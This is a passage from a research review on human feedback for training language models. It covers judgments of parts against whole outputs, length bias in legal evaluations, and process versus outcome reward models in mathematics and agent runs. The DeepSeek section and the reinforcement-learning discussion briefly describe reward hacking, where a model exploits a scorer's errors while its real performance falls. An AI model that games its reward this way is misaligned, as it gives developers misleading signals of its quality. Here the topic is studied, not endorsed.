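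*StepWiser* (2025) describes a way to label each step by the chance of success after it, but points out that this ignores progress. A step that leaves the chance at 90 percent gets a high score even though it didn't improve anything. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* avoids this by judging each step on the change in the reward model's score since the end of the previous step.

Instructions to human annotators can mix the quality of a decision with its chance of success. *ToolComp* (2025), a test of models that use software tools, had annotators mark a step correct if it was "a reasonable action towards achieving the final answer," which covers both. Annotators also had to fix each incorrect step before the model continued, so earlier mistakes did not confuse their judgment of later steps.

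*Efficient Reasoning Exploration via State-Conditioned Latent Steering with Progress Guidance* (2026) assesses first whether a step is valid and then, separately, how much progress it makes. A valid step therefore gets a negative label if it clearly repeats an earlier one. But a language model assigns these labels, and the only human input came from two doctoral students who checked 200 examples.

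### Evidence from language

All the experiments described here on how people judge fragments used simple simulated tasks with known rewards. A van has a destination and a reward for every move, so researchers can calculate its regret exactly. Nobody can do that for a sentence about painkillers, and there seem to be no comparable experiments on text.

The closest work tests training methods. In *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models*, Kim, Cho and colleagues (2026) argue that people judge unfinished reasoning by imagining how it will continue and what the model could have done instead. They built a training method based on regret and compared it with direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. A small model solved 57.4 percent of the MATH500 problems when trained with the regret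 method and 52.8 percent when trained with DPO. The regret method also beat DPO on most of the other tests, although KTO, another existing method, did better than the regret method on several.

No people judged fragments in these experiments, so the results don't show how people would judge them. The mathematics comparisons came from checking final answers, and the chat comparisons were synthetic. In one experiment, Kim and colleagues cut the last 16 to 80 tokens from correct solutions and labeled the shortened versions as worse, assuming that people would dislike unfinished reasoning. Adding these examples raised DPO's accuracy on school mathematics problems from about 73 to 78 percent, while the regret method stayed at about 80. This suggests that the regret method already favors finished solutions, but the experiment didn't test whether people prefer them.

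Mathematics would be the easiest place to run the missing experiment. Researchers could estimate how likely a step is to lead to the right answer by having a model finish the solution from that step many times and counting the correct answers. They could then ask one group of annotators whether the step is correct, another whether it is likely to lead to the right answer, and a third whether it was a good choice, and see which groups' answers correlate with the estimates.

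## What happens when the same people judge both parts and wholes of AI outputs?

Several studies have collected judgments of both parts and wholes of AI outputs, usually from the same pool of people, and the results conflict. Models trained on marked passages did better than models trained on choices between whole answers. But lawyers who scored documents against a list of criteria were much worse at ranking them than lawyers who compared whole documents. Most of the researchers needed a further standard, such as a new round of human comparisons, to decide which judgments were better, and their choice of standard affected the results.

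### Marking mistakes

*Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training* (Wu, Hu and colleagues, 2023) reports an early experiment with questions that can have more than one answer, such as who was prime minister of Canada in 1920 (two people held the office that year). A small language model answered the questions from Wikipedia passages. Fifteen workers who had passed a qualifying test then gave feedback in two ways. In one task, they marked and corrected the mistakes in a single answer. In the other, they saw four answers to a question and picked the better one in each pair, with ties allowed.

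The workers marked three kinds of mistake, which the researchers turned into labels on pieces of three sizes. Irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent passages became labels on sub-sentences, the pieces between commas and semicolons. Factual errors became labels on sentences. Missing information became a label only on the whole answer, since it can't be marked at a specific point in the text.

Workers were instructed to mark any passage that repeated earlier text and to identify what it repeated. This required judging each passage in context, so a worker who followed the instructions would mark the repeated warning in the painkiller answer.

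Wu and colleagues trained one model on the marks and another on the comparisons, and had workers evaluate both on 200 new questions. The model trained on marks made fewer mistakes of every kind than the other model. Its answer was more complete in 19.5 percent of cases and less complete in 9.5 percent. Training on comparisons reduced factual errors but increased irrelevant, repetitive and incoherent passages.

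This test favored the model trained on marks, because it counted the same mistakes that the training had targeted. When workers compared the answers overall, they preferred that model in 30.5 percent of cases (61) and the other model in 24.5 percent (49), and called the rest a tie. The gap could easily be due to chance.

A second experiment by Wu and colleagues shows that finer rewards can help even when they favor the same finished texts as a single reward for the whole text. Models continued prompts that often lead to toxic writing. The rewards came from Perspective, a program that was trained on human ratings and scores a text's toxicity from 0 to 1. One model received a single reward at the end, equal to 1 minus the toxicity of the whole text. Another received a reward after each sentence, equal to the drop in the text's toxicity since the previous sentence.

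When the sentence rewards are added up, the intermediate terms cancel, as they do for the contributions of the painkiller sentences, so both methods rank finished texts in the same order. Yet the model trained with sentence rewards ended up less toxic. The most toxic of its four continuations had a toxicity of 0.081 on average, compared with 0.130 for the other model. The sentence rewards helped because they gave the training algorithm information about where the toxicity was.

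### Rewriting what people disliked

*Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues, 2025) is a harder test of finer judgments, because people decided the winner by comparing whole answers. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model, wrote pairs of long answers to demanding questions about reviews, news articles, Wikipedia pages and research papers. Four annotators marked the passages they liked or disliked in both answers, ticked reasons for each mark and then chose the better answer.

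The annotators marked about nine times as many disliked passages as liked ones, 1,303 against 145 in 277 answers. The marked passages averaged about 80 words, so many of them were closer in length to a paragraph than a phrase.

The same small model then rewrote the disliked passages one at a time, from left to right, using the annotator's reasons. Each pair of consecutive versions became a training example, with the later version labeled as better. CH-Wang and colleagues compared several ways of training on these rewrites against ordinary training on the annotators' choices between answers. Human judges made 263 comparisons of the resulting models' answers to 40 new questions, and the researchers converted these to Elo ratings, the system used in chess.

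| What the model learned from | Elo rating from human judges |
|---|---|
| No further training | 1383 |
| Choices between two whole answers | 1465 |
| The first rewrite of each answer | 1525 |
| The original answer and the final version | 1612 |
| Single rewrites, limited to 277 pairs | 1620 |
| All 1,303 single rewrites | 1634 |

On the usual Elo scale, a lead of 169 points means people should prefer the model trained on all the rewrites to the one trained on choices about 73 percent of the time. The estimate is imprecise, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 4 to 247 points, and the best model's leads over the models trained with the other three rewrite methods could be due to chance. An automatic judge based on GPT-4, which made many more comparisons, rated the model trained on all the rewrites 1629 and the one trained on choices 1376.

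The experiment compared two whole procedures, so it can't show how much of the gain came from the human marks. A language model wrote the improved passages with access to the source document. A model that rewrote its answers without any human marks might also have produced useful training pairs, but CH-Wang and colleagues did not test this. The methods also used different training formulas, because they picked whichever worked best for each.

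Only the models trained on rewrites had an extra round of training to imitate the final versions. This probably doesn't explain the gain, since a model that had only the extra round scored 1377, slightly below the untrained model. It is unclear whether the procedure would help a much stronger model, whose answers may contain fewer passages it could easily repair.

### Scoring criteria or comparing documents

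The lawyers' results suggest the opposite. For *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) recruited 51 lawyers with a median of 10 years' experience to judge AI-written work on 30 legal tasks, such as drafting a client email or finding weaknesses in a motion. For each task, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote documents at three intended levels of quality. The prompt asked for "excellent," "good" or "intermediate" depth, precision, completeness, clarity of reasoning, judgment and nuance.

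Every lawyer used both methods, but on different tasks. In one task, she scored the three documents against a rubric of 2 to 26 criteria that other legal experts had written. In the next, she compared the three documents in pairs and picked the better one each time. The researchers then checked how well each method recovered the intended order.

| Measure | Comparing documents | Scoring by rubric |
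|---|---|---|
| Average rank correlation with the intended order | 0.908 | 0.150 |
| Single judgments that matched the intended order | 66.9% | 54.2% |

A rank correlation of 1 means the order is exactly right, and random orders average 0. With three documents, swapping two neighbors gives 0.5. The researchers pooled all the lawyers' judgments on a task before calculating the correlation, which is why it can be so high even though one in three single comparisons was wrong. If 17 lawyers vote independently and each is right 67 percent of the time, the majority is right about 93 percent of the time. Adding lawyers would not help this way if a rubric fails to measure the difference between the documents.

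When Yang and colleagues compared documents from different levels on individual criteria, the two documents received equal points about three quarters of the time. The better document received more points in 13 to 14 percent of cases and fewer in 10 to 12 percent. Most criteria in a sample of five rubrics concerned completeness, which may be why the rubrics missed much of the intended difference, since a document can mention every required point and still analyze them poorly. Removing the penalties for errors barely changed the lawyers' results.

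The experiment changed two things at once. Lawyers who used the rubric judged by separate criteria and scored each document on its own, while the others compared two documents side by side and gave an overall verdict. Some of the advantage of the overall verdicts may therefore come from joint evaluation, which makes it easier to notice what one document lacks. Separating the two effects would have required lawyers who gave each document one overall score, or who compared documents criterion by criterion.

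The intended order is also an imperfect standard. A lawyer with over 30 years' experience reviewed ways of creating the quality levels and found the prompts realistic, but nobody established that each "excellent" document was better than its "good" counterpart. GPT-5.4, another AI model, preferred the excellent document in 69 of 100 pairs. That check compared whole documents, so it may have favored levels that comparisons can detect.

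Real documents also have more mixed strengths; for example, a brief may be thorough but unclear. Yang and colleagues had GPT-5.4 judge documents with mixed strengths. Its comparisons matched the intended order 58 percent of the time, and its rubric scores matched it 45 percent of the time, a gap similar to the one for the original documents. They did not repeat this test with lawyers.

Lawyers with at least 20 years of practice agreed least with the intended order, matching it in 55.7 percent of comparisons, while those with 4 to 7 years matched it in 74.3 percent. The senior group had only seven lawyers, so the difference may be due to chance, but it could also mean that experts value something other than what the prompts produced.

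### How much of the preference is about length?

In the legal study, the document with the higher intended quality was also the longer one in 99.3 percent of comparisons, so lawyers could have recovered the intended order almost perfectly without judging quality, by always picking the longer document. The excellent version was typically twice as long as the intermediate one.

Yang and colleagues therefore reversed the lengths. Twelve of the lawyers returned to judge 300 pairs in which the excellent document was unchanged but the weaker one was replaced by a version longer than the excellent one. If the excellent document had 1,500 words and the weaker one 1,000, for example, the new version had about 2,000. These lawyers had preferred the excellent document in 70.3 percent of the pairs before the change, and they preferred it in 43.7 percent afterward.

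To estimate how much length mattered, the researchers assumed that being longer helps a document as much as being shorter hurts it. Let $L$ be the effect of length and $Q$ the effect of everything else. Then

$$0.5 + Q + L = 0.703 \qquad \text{and} \qquad 0.5 + Q - L = 0.437$$

Subtracting the second equation from the first gives an $L$ of 0.133, which leaves a $Q$ of 0.07. The original preference was 20.3 points above chance, and length accounts for 13.3 of those points, or about 66 percent. This estimate is rough because there were only 12 lawyers, and its confidence interval runs from about 44 to 94 percent.

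Some of that 66 percent of the preference may have been reasonable. A lawyer may prefer a longer memo because it covers an exception that the shorter one leaves out. The longer versions of the weaker documents may also have been better, since the model had more room for analysis. And if lawyers simply liked length, their preference should have been stronger when the gap in length was larger, but in the original comparisons they chose the better document 64 percent of the time when the gap was smallest and 66 percent when it was largest.

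The reversal weakens the case for comparisons. The formula implies that the lawyers would have preferred the excellent document about 57 percent of the time if both had been equally long. That is close to the 54.2 percent for rubrics, although the two figures come from different sets of pairs. The rubrics might also have done worse with the lengths reversed, because a longer document can satisfy more criteria about completeness, but nobody scored the new versions by rubric.

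Finer rewards can also affect length. When Wu and colleagues removed the reward for avoiding irrelevant and repetitive text, answers grew by about three quarters and the model copied large amounts from the source passages. The remaining rewards favored covering more information and added credit for each sentence without a factual error, so copying true sentences raised the total reward. Even lowering the weight on relevance from 0.4 to 0.2 lengthened answers by nearly half. A developer who combines finer judgments has to decide how much an extra sentence is worth, whereas people who compare whole answers make that decision themselves.

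### Do the parts predict the overall choice?

In *SpeechCritic*, Huo, Mehta and colleagues (2026) had 20 native Japanese speakers listen to an English recording and two Japanese versions of it. Most of the Japanese versions were produced by speech synthesis. Listeners chose the better version overall, then compared the two on voice, emotion, timing, pronunciation and audio faults, and could call a tie on any of these.

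Three listeners judged most pairs. For each dimension, the researchers subtracted the votes for version B from the votes for version A and divided by the number of listeners. They then added the five results with equal weights. Suppose two of three listeners preferred A's emotion and one preferred B's, and all three preferred B's timing. If the other three dimensions were tied, the total is 1/3 − 1, or about −0.67, which predicts that listeners prefer B overall.

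This sum predicted the majority's overall choice in 93.0 percent of 302 pairs. A formula that gave each dimension its own weight did no better, at 92.1 percent. For Spanish speech, where listeners agreed less, the equally weighted sum predicted 82.6 percent of choices.

The setup made a good result likely. Listeners gave their overall verdict first, so they may have judged the dimensions in a way that fitted it, which psychologists call a halo effect. The same listeners supplied both the dimension votes and the overall choices, so differences in taste between listeners couldn't reduce the accuracy. The researchers also created many of the pairs by varying one of the five dimensions, such as the speaker's voice or accent. The dimensions might explain less of people's choices between recordings that differ in ways nobody planned.

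Other judgments of parts did not reveal the overall preference at all. In *Identifying, Explaining, and Correcting Ableist Language with AI*, Smith, Chilton and Bragg (2026) asked more than 100 disabled people to evaluate two sets of notes on a short story. The notes pointed out language that demeans disabled people, explained the problem and suggested corrections. GPT-4o wrote one set. The researchers compiled the other from comments by disabled people, editing summaries that GPT-4o had drafted. Participants believed that both sets came from AI.

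For every sentence with a note, participants rated the choice of words, the explanation and the correction. They agreed with about 72 percent of these in both the AI and human sets, with no significant difference on any of the three. Adding up the sentence ratings would have suggested a tie, but when participants chose between the sets, 43.9 percent preferred the AI's notes, 23.4 percent preferred the human ones and the rest had no preference.

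Participants liked the consistency and accessible style of the AI's notes, qualities that are hard to see in a single note. But before choosing, they had also read each set's fully revised story and separate analysis of its themes. The AI wrote its analysis as short, organized points, while the human set's analysis was more like an essay. The overall preference could have come from this analysis rather than from how the sentence notes worked together. The lack of a significant difference also doesn't prove that the sentence notes were equally good.

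A third result comes from *Beyond Thumbs Up/Down* (Collins, Kim and colleagues, 2024), which used about 5,000 AI-generated images that people had rated from 1 to 4 for how well they suited a particular purpose. One reward model learned to predict the average rating directly. Others first predicted up to twelve attributes, such as whether the image was distorted or matched the nouns in the prompt, then combined them into an overall score.

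The direct model predicted the ratings of new images better than the model with attributes did. That comparison partly reflected who supplied the data, because AI systems labeled the attributes and people gave only the overall ratings. The advantage disappeared when people compared the images that each kind of model rated highly. The direct model's choice received 25.6 percent of votes, the choice of the model with attributes received 24.9 percent, and about half of the votes were "unsure."

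### Time and agreement

Judging parts can take barely longer than judging the whole, or several times as long. This seems to depend mainly on whether people can mark a problem as they read or have to answer a separate question about each criterion.

| Material | Judging wholes | Judging parts |
|---|---|---|
| Short factual answers | About 6 minutes to compare four answers in pairs | About 6 minutes to mark and correct one answer |
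| Long answers about a document | 419 seconds to choose between two answers | 455 seconds to choose and also mark both answers |
| Legal documents | 1.9 minutes per comparison | 4.7 minutes per document scored |
| Images | 53 seconds for an overall comparison | 13 to 56 seconds for each of eight attributes |

In the study by CH-Wang and colleagues, marking added only 9 percent to annotators' time because they already had to read two long answers carefully. By contrast, comparing images on all eight attributes would take about 186 seconds, 3.5 times as long as one overall comparison. Much of that time would be wasted, because people were unsure which image was funnier in 98.6 percent of cases and which was more disturbing in 83.2 percent.

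The lawyers' speed is harder to interpret. After comparing two of the three documents, a lawyer had only one new document to read, so later comparisons should have gone quickly. But Yang and colleagues point out that some of the time saved may have come from shortcuts, such as favoring the longer document.

Agreement between annotators depends heavily on whether they judge the same pieces of text by the same definitions. In the study by Wu and colleagues, two workers agreed about irrelevance, repetition and incoherence in 83 percent of sub-sentences, about factual errors in 92 percent of sentences, and about missing information in 85 percent of whole answers. These percentages include agreement by chance. Workers found something missing in 75 percent of answers, so two people guessing at that rate would agree 62.5 percent of the time. Wu and colleagues report that agreement on comparisons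 was lower but give no figure.

When annotators choose for themselves what to mark, they may agree very little. CH-Wang and colleagues measured agreement with kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.47 for which answer was better, but negligible for exact passages and reasons. The annotators weren't asked to mark every fault, so one might have accepted another's marks without having made them herself. A developer therefore can't assume that an annotator approved of the text she left unmarked.

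When a concept is open to interpretation, people can share an overall verdict without agreeing on which sentences justify it, even when the units are fixed. In an earlier part of the study by Smith and colleagues, disabled people judged whether each sentence of a story was ableist, and their agreement (kappa) ranged from 0.18 to 0.40 depending on the story. Yet in five of the seven groups, most people agreed that the story as a whole was ableist.

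The legal study doesn't allow a clean comparison of agreement because the lawyers rarely saw exactly the same documents. A lawyer's choice between two quality levels matched the majority of her colleagues 66.2 percent of the time. Rubric scores had moderate reliability (0.442) on documents that several lawyers scored.

### Why the results conflict

Marking mistakes and scoring an output against criteria are different tasks, though both are finer-grained than an overall judgment. An annotator who marks a passage reports a problem she noticed. A lawyer who fills in a rubric answers questions someone else thought of in advance, so her score can't reflect a strength or weakness that the questions leave out.

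Collins and colleagues tested what happens when feedback covers the wrong attributes. They replaced human ratings with an artificial rule that labeled an image good or bad according to whether it was photorealistic, visually compelling and chaotic. A reward model that learned these three attributes predicted the labels better than one that learned only the labels. Adding other attributes helped little, and when the model learned only attributes that weren't in the rule, its accuracy fell sharply. Finer feedback helped when the researchers knew which attributes mattered, but they usually don't know this about real preferences.

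This may explain much of the contrast between the speech and legal studies. Huo and colleagues varied the recordings along the same five dimensions that listeners judged. The legal experts wrote their rubrics for the tasks, without knowing how the documents would later differ. A rubric designed around depth and nuance might have done better, but it could also fail in the opposite way, by giving one quality too many lines and therefore too much weight.

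The studies also used the judgments differently. A rubric's total is accurate only if the points reflect how much each criterion matters and the criteria don't interact. CH-Wang and colleagues never added up their annotators' marks. They assumed only that an answer improves when a model repairs a passage that someone disliked. This assumption is weaker than additivity, but it can also fail. They note that a half-revised answer may be inconsistent in style or purpose.

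The remaining difference is what counted as success.

| Material | Who chose the parts | What decided the result |
|---|---|---|
| Short factual answers | Workers, within the researchers' categories | Counts of the same mistakes and overall comparisons |
| Long answers about a document | Annotators | Overall comparisons |
| Legal documents | Legal experts, before the documents existed | The quality level requested in the prompt |
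| Images | Researchers | Overall ratings and comparisons |
| Speech | Researchers | Listeners' overall choices |

A test based on overall judgments should favor a model trained on overall judgments, just as counting mistakes favors a model trained on marked mistakes. The result from CH-Wang and colleagues is therefore the strongest evidence here for finer feedback, because the models trained on rewrites did better on a test that should have favored the model trained on overall judgments. In the experiment by Wu and colleagues, the finer method led to clearly fewer mistakes but did at most slightly better on overall preference.

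But length can also influence an overall comparison, as it did in the legal study. CH-Wang and colleagues told the rewriting model to keep each edit about as long as the original text unless the feedback called for a change. This makes it less likely that the trained models won by writing more, but doesn't rule that out, because annotators could object that a passage lacked detail, which would justify a longer edit. Separating a real preference from an effect of the question requires further checks. None of these studies measured whether the preferred output was more useful to the person who needed it, such as a client who relied on the legal advice.

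## When does feedback on each step help?

Feedback on single steps has the strongest record in mathematics. A computer can check a final answer there without relying on anyone's opinion, which gives researchers a standard that the studies of legal documents and long answers lacked.

An outcome reward model scores only the complete output. For mathematics, it is usually trained on whether the final answer was right, which is very easy to check. A process reward model scores every step, so a person or an automated method has to label each one.

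### How to build a process reward model

Suppose the problem is "A jacket costs $80 after a 20 percent discount. What did it cost before?" A language model writes two solutions.

Solution A:

1. After the discount, the jacket costs 80 percent of its original price.
2. $80 divided by 0.8 is $100, so it cost $100.

Solution B:

1. The discount is 20 percent.
2. Twenty percent of $80 is $16.
3. So the shop took $16 off the price.
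4. $80 plus $16 is $96, so it cost $96.

The developer first splits many such solutions into steps, here at the line breaks. A labeler then marks each step as correct or incorrect. In solution B, the first two steps are correct and the third is incorrect, because the shop took off $20. The developer trains a model to predict these labels from the problem and the steps so far. For a new step, the model returns the probability that it is correct. To compare whole solutions, the developer combines the step scores into one number, usually by multiplying them or taking the lowest.

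The two rules can disagree. Here are some invented scores from an imperfect process reward model that is a little unsure about A's opening and too trusting of B's mistake:

| Solution | Step scores | Product | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (correct) | 0.82, 0.98 | 0.80 | 0.82 |
| B (wrong) | 0.95, 0.95, 0.85, 0.95 | 0.73 | 0.85 |

Solution A ranks higher by the product of the step scores, and B ranks higher by the minimum. The product estimates the probability that the whole solution is right, but it also penalizes length. If A's division were spelled out in four steps that scored 0.95 each, A's product would fall to 0.67, below B's, although the reasoning would be the same. Its minimum would stay at 0.82. So the ranking by product depends partly on where the developer divides a solution into steps.

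### The first large comparisons

Uesato, Kushman and colleagues at DeepMind (2022) compared feedback on each step with feedback on the final answer for grade-school word problems in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*. Annotators saw a reference solution beside the model's solution and marked the first step with a major mistake, if there was one. A major mistake was a false statement, or a step that the model would have to undo to reach the right solution. The researchers then labeled every step before that one correct and the rest incorrect. In solution B, this makes step 4 incorrect even though its arithmetic is fine. They got 9,856 step labels from 1,560 solutions.

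They measured wrong final answers and also flawed reasoning behind right answers, which only people could find.

| How the model learned and chose its answer | Wrong final answers | Right answers with flawed reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on its own solutions that reached the right answer | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Trained to imitate human solutions | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Imitation, with an outcome reward model to choose | 14.8% | 4.4% |
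| Imitation, with a process reward model to choose | 14.1% | 3.5% |

In every row, the model wrote 96 solutions to each problem. In the first two rows it gave the most common answer, and in the others it used a reward model's scores.

Step-by-step feedback hardly improved the final answers. It mattered more for the reasoning, since about a fifth of the right answers in the first row had a mistake in their reasoning. But the outcome reward model also removed most of these mistakes. Its scores agreed more closely with the annotators' step labels than with the outcome labels it was trained on, plausibly because it is easier to predict whether an answer is right by checking the steps than by working out the answer itself.

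The difference between the last two rows means little. The 4.4 percent figure ranges from 0.6 to 8.3 percent, depending on whether both annotators or just one had to find a mistake. The process reward model also started as a copy of the outcome reward model, so the step labels only adjusted it.

The following year, *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) found a clear advantage for step labels. The OpenAI researchers used harder competition problems, stronger models based on GPT-4 and about 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions. Labelers marked each step positive, neutral or negative. They knew the final answer, but the researchers withheld reference solutions to avoid biasing them toward one route.

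For most of the data, labelers stopped at the first negative step. This made outcome labels and step labels simple to compare. If a solution is correct, both imply that every step is fine. If a ten-step solution is wrong, the first mistake could be in any of the ten steps, and only the step labels identify which one. The rule also limited the labeling work, since a person without an answer key has to find a mistake anyway before calling a solution wrong.

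Lightman and colleagues used the reward models only to choose among solutions, not to train the model that wrote them. When the process reward model chose from 1,860 attempts at each of 500 problems, it picked a correct one 78.2 percent of the time. On 234 questions from recent mathematics and science exams, with 100 attempts at each, it was right 72.9 percent of the time, compared with 63.8 percent for the outcome reward model and 61.3 percent for taking the most common answer.

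However, the two reward models were trained on different solutions. The researchers had chosen convincing wrong solutions for people to label step by step, while they trained the outcome reward model on a random set more than ten times as large. To make a fair comparison, they used the large process reward model as a stand-in for the labelers and trained smaller reward models on identical solutions. The models trained on step labels did better at every amount of data. They also did better than models trained on outcome labels that counted a solution as correct only if every step passed, so the gain came from knowing where the first mistake was as well as from catching right answers with bad reasoning. Since no people labeled solutions in this second experiment, it shows how much step labels help if they are about as accurate as the large model's.

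Lightman and colleagues think the amount of feedback explains why Uesato and colleagues found so little difference between step and outcome feedback. In their own data, a small number of step labels did about as well as a large number of outcome labels, and step labels did better when the numbers of both increased.

They also tried four ways of combining the scores, taking either the product or the minimum and counting neutral steps as either good or bad. The results ranged from 77.4 to 78.2 percent, a difference of four problems, so the choice of rule that reversed the ranking of the jacket solutions made almost no difference here.

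### Step labels without people

Expert labels are expensive, so researchers looked for substitutes. *Math-Shepherd* (2023) labels each step by having a language model finish the solution from that point several times and checking how often the final answer is right. With four completions per step, 86 percent of its labels for grade-school math problems were accurate.

These labels measure how likely a step is to lead to the right answer, and even a false step can lead there. A strong model that continues solution B after "So the shop took $16 off the price" might notice the mistake and still reach $100. In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, Alibaba's Qwen team generated eight completions from each step of a solution. In one version of its labels, a step was marked correct if at least one of the eight reached the right answer.

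The team compared process reward models trained on three kinds of labels. In one test, the models had to find the first error in a solution or confirm that there was none. The score combines the share of flawed solutions where a model found the first error with the share of error-free solutions it accepted. In the other test, the models chose among eight solutions, and a computer checked the final answers.

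| Source of the step labels | Training examples | Finding the first error | Choosing among eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 264,000 | 56.5 | 64.9% |
| A language model's verdict on each step | 860,000 | 46.5 | 65.3% |
| Completions from each step | 860,000 | 40.1 | 65.9% |

The model trained on human labels was the best at finding errors and the worst at choosing answers. Each method did best on the test closest to what its labels measured, since people had judged whether steps were correct and the completions had measured whether the answer would be right. Choosing answers is also a weak test, because the three models differed by only a point and taking the most common answer beat them all, at 66.2 percent. On the hardest problems, the model trained on completions accepted only 54 percent of the sound solutions, compared with 86 percent for the model trained on human labels.

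The team got better results by keeping only solutions for which the completions and the language model's verdicts agreed on where the error was. That left 40 percent of the data, and a model trained on it found errors about as well as one trained on all the language model's verdicts.

Other substitutes do not use completions. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (2025) describes FOVER, which gets its step labels from formal verification tools, programs that check logical statements mechanically. These labels are accurate, but only for steps that a developer can express in the tool's language. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* trains reward models without labels for either steps or final answers.

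### Why DeepSeek relied on outcomes

The Chinese company DeepSeek tried process reward models, which score each reasoning step, early in the development of its reasoning model R1, then abandoned them. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) summarizes the reasons DeepSeek reported. In general reasoning, it is hard to define a step and to judge whether an intermediate step is correct. DeepSeek also warned that using a model to score steps "inevitably leads to reward hacking," in which the language model learns to exploit the scorer's mistakes, and that developers would need to keep retraining the scorer. For the first version, R1-Zero, DeepSeek instead used simple rules to check the final answer and the format.

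Reward hacking also affects models that score whole answers. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that scores from a helpfulness reward model kept rising during training while performance on programming problems fell. A developer who replaces step scores with learned outcome scores therefore still has much of the problem. DeepSeek avoided it in mathematics by using a rule to check answers.

The finished R1 solved 97.3 percent of the MATH500 problems, so a developer can reach high accuracy without step labels. But R1 was built on a much stronger model than those of 2023, so this result doesn't show that step labels would have been useless.

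R1-Zero's training also made steps harder to label. As the model learned to recheck its own work, words such as "wait," "mistake" and "verify" became five to seven times as common. Labelers who stop at the first error would miss any later steps where the model corrects it.

The value of feedback on each step also seems to depend on how the reward model is used. In their survey, Liu and colleagues find that process reward models are often better than outcome reward models at choosing among finished solutions or guiding a search. In reinforcement learning the advantage is less clear, and outcome rewards sometimes work better. This makes sense because a model trained against a reward model for thousands of rounds has many chances to learn to exploit its errors, while a solution written without regard to the reward model would exploit them only by accident.

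### Who labels steps in 2026

People still label individual steps, but in several recent projects they label only a small number, to test automatic judges or to study failures. For *Hard2Verify* (2025), a test based on very difficult mathematics, experts spent over 500 hours marking solutions step by step, with official solutions for reference.

Much of the new work concerns agents. *AgentProcessBench* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) contains 8,509 human labels on 1,000 agent runs, about a hundredth as many labels as OpenAI collected for mathematics. Each message from the agent counts as a step. A step gets +1 if it is correct and makes progress, −1 if it is wrong or harmful, and 0 if it is reasonable but achieves little, such as trying to open a valid web address when the site is down.

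Two annotators labeled each run independently and agreed on 89.1 percent of steps (a kappa of 0.77). Because people in pilot studies had disagreed about complicated runs, the annotators could see official solutions and labels from three language models, which may have brought their answers closer together. But they didn't simply copy the models, whose labels matched the final human ones only 67 to 72 percent of the time.

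The labels show that steps and outcomes can be only loosely connected. In one set of tasks requiring many tool calls, 64 percent of the steps in failed runs were correct. In every set, some successful runs contained wrong steps, which made up 4 to 14 percent of the total. A weak model could also score well on its steps by stopping early, before it made many mistakes.

As runs get longer, people shift from labeling steps themselves to checking a model's labels. *Failure as a Process* (2026) covers more than 63,000 steps by coding agents. Claude Opus 4.6 drafted the labels, then two people reviewed each failed run and made the final decisions. They agreed closely (kappas from 0.78 to 0.94), but both had started from the same draft. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), a language model did all the labeling, and its reported confidence was high for only 38 of 96 runs.

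Using models instead of people to label steps is risky if the models agree with each other more than with people. Huang, Arokiaraj and colleagues (2026) report in *Annotrace*, a tool for labeling agent runs, that two models gave the same label 91 percent of the time. In *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents* (2026), a person and a model sorted 56 steps by what the agent was doing, and agreed little better than chance about which steps involved reasoning (a kappa of 0.14) or planning (0.22). The two projects used different labels, and 56 steps labeled by one person are very little evidence, but agreement between models can't show that they label steps as people would.

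Huang and colleagues also point out that nobody has settled what the smallest unit to label should be. It could be a message, a single tool call or a whole task that one agent hands to another. Some researchers avoid the problem by asking for a verdict on the complete run, but this can still take a lot of work. The human verdicts for *OSReward* (2026), a test of judges for agents that operate computers, took about 800 hours.

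### Can outcomes alone show which steps were good?

Given these costs, it matters how much a learner loses by seeing only outcomes. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, proved that the loss can be modest. In their setting, each step has a hidden reward and the outcome is the sum of these rewards. The learner looks for step rewards whose sums best match the outcomes it has seen, then uses them to predict how well a new model will do. Apart from a factor for how many reward functions the learner has to consider, the error in that prediction is at most proportional to

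$$\sqrt{\frac{H^3\,C}{n}}$$

where $H$ is the number of steps, $n$ is the number of examples and $C$ measures coverage. If $C$ stays the same, a problem with twice as many steps needs eight times as many examples to keep the same bound. That is costly but manageable.

The crucial condition is coverage, which means that the data must already contain, often enough, every step the new model will take, in the situation where it will take it. $C$ is the largest ratio of how often the new model takes a step in a given situation to how often the data contains that step there. For example, if the new model always takes a step that the data contains half the time, the ratio for that step is 2.

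A delivery van on a grid can meet this condition easily, because many routes pass through the same square and each one provides data about it. The condition is harder to meet for text if the "situation" is everything written so far. Suppose a new model always writes a particular version of each of 20 steps, and the old model wrote each of those versions half the time. If earlier wording doesn't matter, $C$ is 2. If every different text counts as a different situation, $C$ is about a million, because the old model wrote all 20 of those versions only once in $2^{20}$ attempts on average.

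The theorem also covers comparisons of whole outputs, if the comparisons follow the Bradley-Terry model. But it guarantees only that the predicted total rewards will be accurate, and the learner may still assign the wrong rewards to individual steps. Training on outcomes can therefore produce a good model without showing what people think of each step.

*The Critical Horizon* (Emadi, 2026) reaches a much more pessimistic result for long chains. It treats reasoning like a production line on which inspectors see only the finished product. Each later stage blurs the difference between a good and a bad early stage, so the evidence about the early stage shrinks by a constant factor. In one example, a factory makes semiconductor wafers in 50 stages and tests 10,000 finished wafers. If 85 percent of the evidence survives each stage, less than a thousandth is left after 47 stages, and the factory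 can't use the final test to judge any stage further back than that. If 90 percent survives, the limit is 72 stages, so the final test is enough to judge all 50.

Trying the same step many times has limited benefit because the attempts resemble each other. If their outcomes have a correlation of 0.2, any number of attempts is worth at most five independent ones. Checking some of the intermediate stages helps more. If every stage adds the same amount of noise to the evidence, evenly spaced checks are best, which suggests that a developer could label every tenth step, for example, instead of all or none.

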